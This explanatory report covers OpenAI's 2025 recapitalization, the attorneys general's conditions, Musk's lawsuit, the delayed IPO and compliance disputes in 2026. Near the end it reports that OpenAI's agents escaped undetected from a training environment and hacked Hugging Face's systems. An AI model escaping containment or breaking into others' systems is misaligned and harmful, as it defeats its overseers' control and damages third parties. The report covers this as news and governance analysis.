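OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock market. A confidential filing lets regulators review the documents before investors see them. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 because Altman wanted a $1tn valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

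In September Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He ruled out listing in 2026. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation that the listing would not happen that year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20bn privately at a valuation of $1.25tn. In September it had sought $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn, but too few investors were interested.

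Altman's explanation is probably incomplete. Safety may well have influenced the decision, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into another company's systems. But reports of a delay began before that disclosure, and weak demand from private investors is a good reason to put off going public.

A listing should also show what stake, if any, Altman has in OpenAI. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and in September 2024 Milmo repeated Reuters' report that he would get some. OpenAI's published list of shareholders does not name him, though he could hold shares within the 47% that belongs to employees and investors. American companies have to disclose their chief executives' holdings in the public version of a listing document, but OpenAI's filing is still confidential.

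### Whether the Guardian's headlines fit

The headline phrase "reverses course" was right about control. In December 2024 OpenAI had planned for the PBC to run itself, but in May 2025 it agreed that the nonprofit would keep appointing the directors. The phrase didn't fit the rest of the plan, because OpenAI went ahead with the PBC, the ordinary shares and the removal of the cap. A reader who saw only the headline could have thought that the restructuring had been called off. Obsolete makes a stronger complaint, that the press treated the plan as a defeat for OpenAI even though it gave the company most of what it had wanted. That seems right about the money, but it understates the concession on control, which OpenAI had resisted for months and which later gave the attorneys general something to attach conditions to.

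"Completes conversion to for-profit" is the weaker headline, because OpenAI's business had been a for-profit company since 2019. The nonprofit remained a nonprofit, changed its name and kept the power to appoint the board. OpenAI converted a for-profit company with capped returns into another kind of for-profit company without the caps. Its own word, "recapitalization", is more exact, though few newspaper readers would know what it meant. Other publications also struggled to describe the change. The New York Times said OpenAI had acted "to separate itself from its roots as a nonprofit", and SiliconANGLE mistakenly called the for-profit the OpenAI Foundation.

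The October headline captures the financial change. Before the restructuring, once an investor's returns reached the cap, any further profit went to a charity. Since October 2025, investors have been able to keep whatever their shares earn, as in any other for-profit company. "OpenAI removes profit cap as nonprofit keeps control" would have been about as short and would have covered both the financial change and the nonprofit's control.

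## Objections from critics, state attorneys general and Elon Musk

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and in 2025 critics urged them to do so. Some critics thought the nonprofit was losing its property. Others worried more about who would control AGI, or doubted that the nonprofit had ever really controlled the business. OpenAI gave its fullest reply on 15 May 2025, in a 13-page letter from its lawyers to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

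### The charity's assets

On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders sent Bonta a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Their argument started from the rule in California law that a charity holds all its assets in trust for its stated purpose.

The petitioners accepted that OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit structure was lawful, but only because the nonprofit's board kept clear control of the business. In their view, that control failed in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and people with money at stake brought him back. They also objected to a change in the nonprofit's purpose, which had originally included releasing technology as open source "when applicable". They argued that OpenAI could not lawfully use gifts received under the old purpose to pursue the new one.

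The petitioners' financial complaint was about Microsoft's later $10bn investment. They said Microsoft received a 49% stake and could take up to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its money. After other investors took their share, the nonprofit would get nothing for years and then at most 2% of profits for the foreseeable future. The petitioners said this broke the federal tax rule against running a charity for private benefit.

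They asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring and move the assets to nonprofits with independent boards. They cited a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and California regulators made sure independent foundations received the full value of the charitable assets.

OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the charity's assets were mainly its financial interests in the business, which it still held. They said it had transferred other assets to the capped-profit company in 2019 in exchange for a stake that an independent valuation had found to be worth as much, and that employees received shares because OpenAI could not recruit them otherwise. They also noted that charities often own businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The health cases, they argued,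 relied on a statute about health facilities.

They also accused the petitioners of "factual misconceptions", since the nonprofit was going to keep control. This was unfair, because the petitioners had described the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, and OpenAI abandoned the part about control only ten days before its lawyers wrote to Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the original plan much as the petitioners did.

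The argument about what the charity owned is stronger, but it applied only until October, when the nonprofit exchanged one of the interests the lawyers had listed, its claim to all profit above the caps, for shares and a warrant. Whether it lost anything depends on how the value of the shares and warrant compares with that of the claim. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own representation that the terms were fair to the nonprofit when he agreed not to object. Outsiders can't check either judgement properly without knowing how many shares the warrant covers.

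### Control over AGI

The open letter *Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, focused more on control of OpenAI than on money. It cited Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony against the restructuring. Besides asking for licences, Altman had told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. He listed the safeguards: the nonprofit controlled the company, profits were capped, most of the board was independent, directors had a duty to humanity, and only the nonprofit would govern AGI. The signatories asked why these had become obstacles by 2024.

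They also warned Jennings and Bonta that their offices would lose power over OpenAI. If a PBC ran OpenAI without the nonprofit above it, no elected official could enforce a duty to the public over how the company developed AGI.

The May letter to Bonta doesn't mention this campaign, but it addresses the argument. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The lawyers argued that falling behind competitors was the greater danger to the mission. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12bn, while Meta planned to spend up to $65bn on AI that year and Google $75bn. If OpenAI could not compete for money, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

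This is a good argument if the public is better off when OpenAI builds AGI than when a rival does. OpenAI's Charter is not based on that assumption, since it commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. The lawyers also said the new directors would balance interests as the directors of any PBC do, and did not offer to put the mission first. The attorneys general evidently wanted more, because in October they required the directors to put the mission first on safety issues.

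### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

The Guardian reported this objection when OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. It quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said he saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) printed the same quotation, so both papers probably took it from a news agency.

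Taken literally, Weissman's statement overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although that was reversed within days. The two sides disagreed about why it was reversed. OpenAI's lawyers called the petitioners' suggestion that employees had backed Altman for money an "outrageous claim" and saw no reason to doubt that the support was sincere. The lawyers also pointed out that OpenAI had since added five independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

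Weissman's point depends less on the employees' motives than either side's account implies. Virtually the whole staff backed Altman, and the board could not enforce its decision. That limited the board's power in practice, whether the staff were concerned about humanity or about their shares.

The Foundation's control of the board also has a legal limit. OpenAI's corporate filings let shareholders remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to stakes, the other shareholders have about 74% and would need roughly nine-tenths of their shares to vote together. That is hard to reach, but the share required would fall as the Foundation sold stock to pay for grants, to about three-quarters if the Foundation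 held 10%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

### The attorneys general's inquiries and conditions

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, 12 days after the Guardian first reported the plan and well before OpenAI announced it. The Delaware Department of Justice says "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta led to OpenAI's reversal on control in May 2025. Jennings then spent months examining the revised plan with outside lawyers and Moelis.

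Meanwhile, child safety became part of the dispute. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) announced on 25 August that 44 attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies about children's use of chatbots. On 5 September Bonta and Jennings sent their own letter to OpenAI's board. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to release AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. This was an ambitious use of charity law, which ordinarily has little to do with product design.

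OpenAI replied that it prioritised safety and agreed that teenagers and adults needed different standards of privacy and freedom. It was introducing parental controls and developing software to predict a user's age. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta was more optimistic by 24 September. He noted that OpenAI had a reason beyond safety to make changes, because he and Jennings were still reviewing its restructuring.

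Bonta's office ended its review by signing a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings ended hers the next day by issuing a "Statement of No Objection". The main conditions in the two documents match, including the rule that the company's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the memorandum published by the California Attorney General, a contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company.

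The conditions on board independence are looser. Most of the company's directors must be independent, and employees and managers don't count as independent. The board itself decides whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgement. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each.

California also got ways to check on OpenAI. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta can hire experts to review such a step at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The memorandum is much weaker on teenagers, because OpenAI promised only to "continue to undertake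 measures to mitigate risks" to them and others, without naming any measures.

Not For Private Gain judged the result "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal. Because the group opposed the restructuring, its acknowledgment of an improvement is good evidence that the attorneys general achieved something. The group also thought they might watch OpenAI more closely than before, though over a narrower range of decisions.

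It makes three other objections. The rule that puts the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests can also conflict with the public's. The nonprofit no longer has the right to govern AGI, one of the safeguards Altman had described to Congress. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the share price rises steeply, which could give the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when its safety committee is deciding whether to hold back a model.

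### Musk's bid and lawsuit

Musk was a critic of the restructuring and a competitor of OpenAI. He sued the company in 2024, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4bn for the nonprofit. The amount was awkward for OpenAI because press reports a month earlier had put the nonprofit's planned stake in the new company at about $30bn.

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Musk's bid was a sham and cited press coverage, including a Guardian opinion column by Chris Stokel-Walker, *Elon Musk owning OpenAI would be a terrible idea* (12 February 2025). Judging by the order of the citations, the column was the source of their phrase "wrecking ball against an opponent". They also cited an Axios report that Musk would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, which suggests he was using it as leverage.

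The lawyers also argued that a price for the nonprofit was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. That was true by May, but when Musk made his offer in February, OpenAI was still planning to take control away from the nonprofit, so it was fair to ask what that control was worth. Musk's bid is still poor evidence of its value, because he may not have meant it seriously.

Bonta's office refused in April 2025 to make Musk a "relator", a private person who sues on the state's behalf. Musk therefore had to rely on his own claims as a donor. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business without his knowledge after he had put in $38m, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The April 2025 petition gives his contribution as $44m or $45m. At the trial in Oakland, OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had no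 conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he had missed a three-year time limit. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The Guardian also reported that Musk lost because of the delay.

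The Decoder (2026) examined the verdict form and found that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing, not whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Musk wrote afterwards that there was no doubt Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The jury had not decided whether they had. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but no ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

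### Disputes over compliance in 2026

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before its one-year deadline, OpenAI named Paul Christiano as the second director it had promised would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who has advised the US government. That October, critics of the restructuring concluded in an *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

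That criticism is fair, but the report card's further suggestion that the appointment was a public relations move is speculation. Christiano's expertise suits the role. A different problem is that California's memorandum refers to "one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which most naturally means that someone already on both boards would leave the company's. OpenAI added a newcomer instead, so none of the existing directors had to give up a seat. Delaware's version requires only that two directors serve solely on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment satisfies it.

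The Guardian reported on 22 July 2026 that OpenAI's models had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the report card, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped undetected from the closed environment where OpenAI was training them. Bonta's office was investigating by early September. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

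The critics link the incident to OpenAI's closure of four safety teams. They say the closures followed the restructuring, but their more detailed account spreads them over roughly two years, so some came before the October 2025 deal. They also say the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but it contains no such obligation. It does entitle the Foundation to the company's staff, research and other resources free of charge where it reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board has the final say in a dispute. The Foundation can use this right to fill any staff shortage on the committee.

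OpenAI has also been accused of dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere would not in itself break the agreement. The change would still be odd for a company that had just promised to put its mission first on safety matters.

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed several others and set up a process for reporting them. It also asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, with independent audits and controls for shutting systems down. This was a change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed a state bill that included outside audits. But according to the report card, OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

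Musk's lawsuit also brought out evidence about directors' personal investments. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has stakes worth more than $2bn in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the deal with the attorneys general, OpenAI signed a $20bn contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

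The critics call this self-dealing. The shareholdings do create conflicts of interest, but self-dealing is a stronger accusation, and it depends largely on whether the directors stayed out of the decisions. The memorandum requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not require directors to sell their stakes in suppliers. The definition of independence also matters, because OpenAI's lawyers had listed D'Angelo as an independent director in their letter to Bonta.

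Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened its own investigation. Catherine Bracy, who campaigned for California to intervene in the restructuring, has also called on the SEC to step in. The SEC can make OpenAI disclose such conflicts of interest to investors, but it cannot enforce a charity's mission. That is still the responsibility of Bonta and Jennings, and Bonta's memorandum reserves all his rights.
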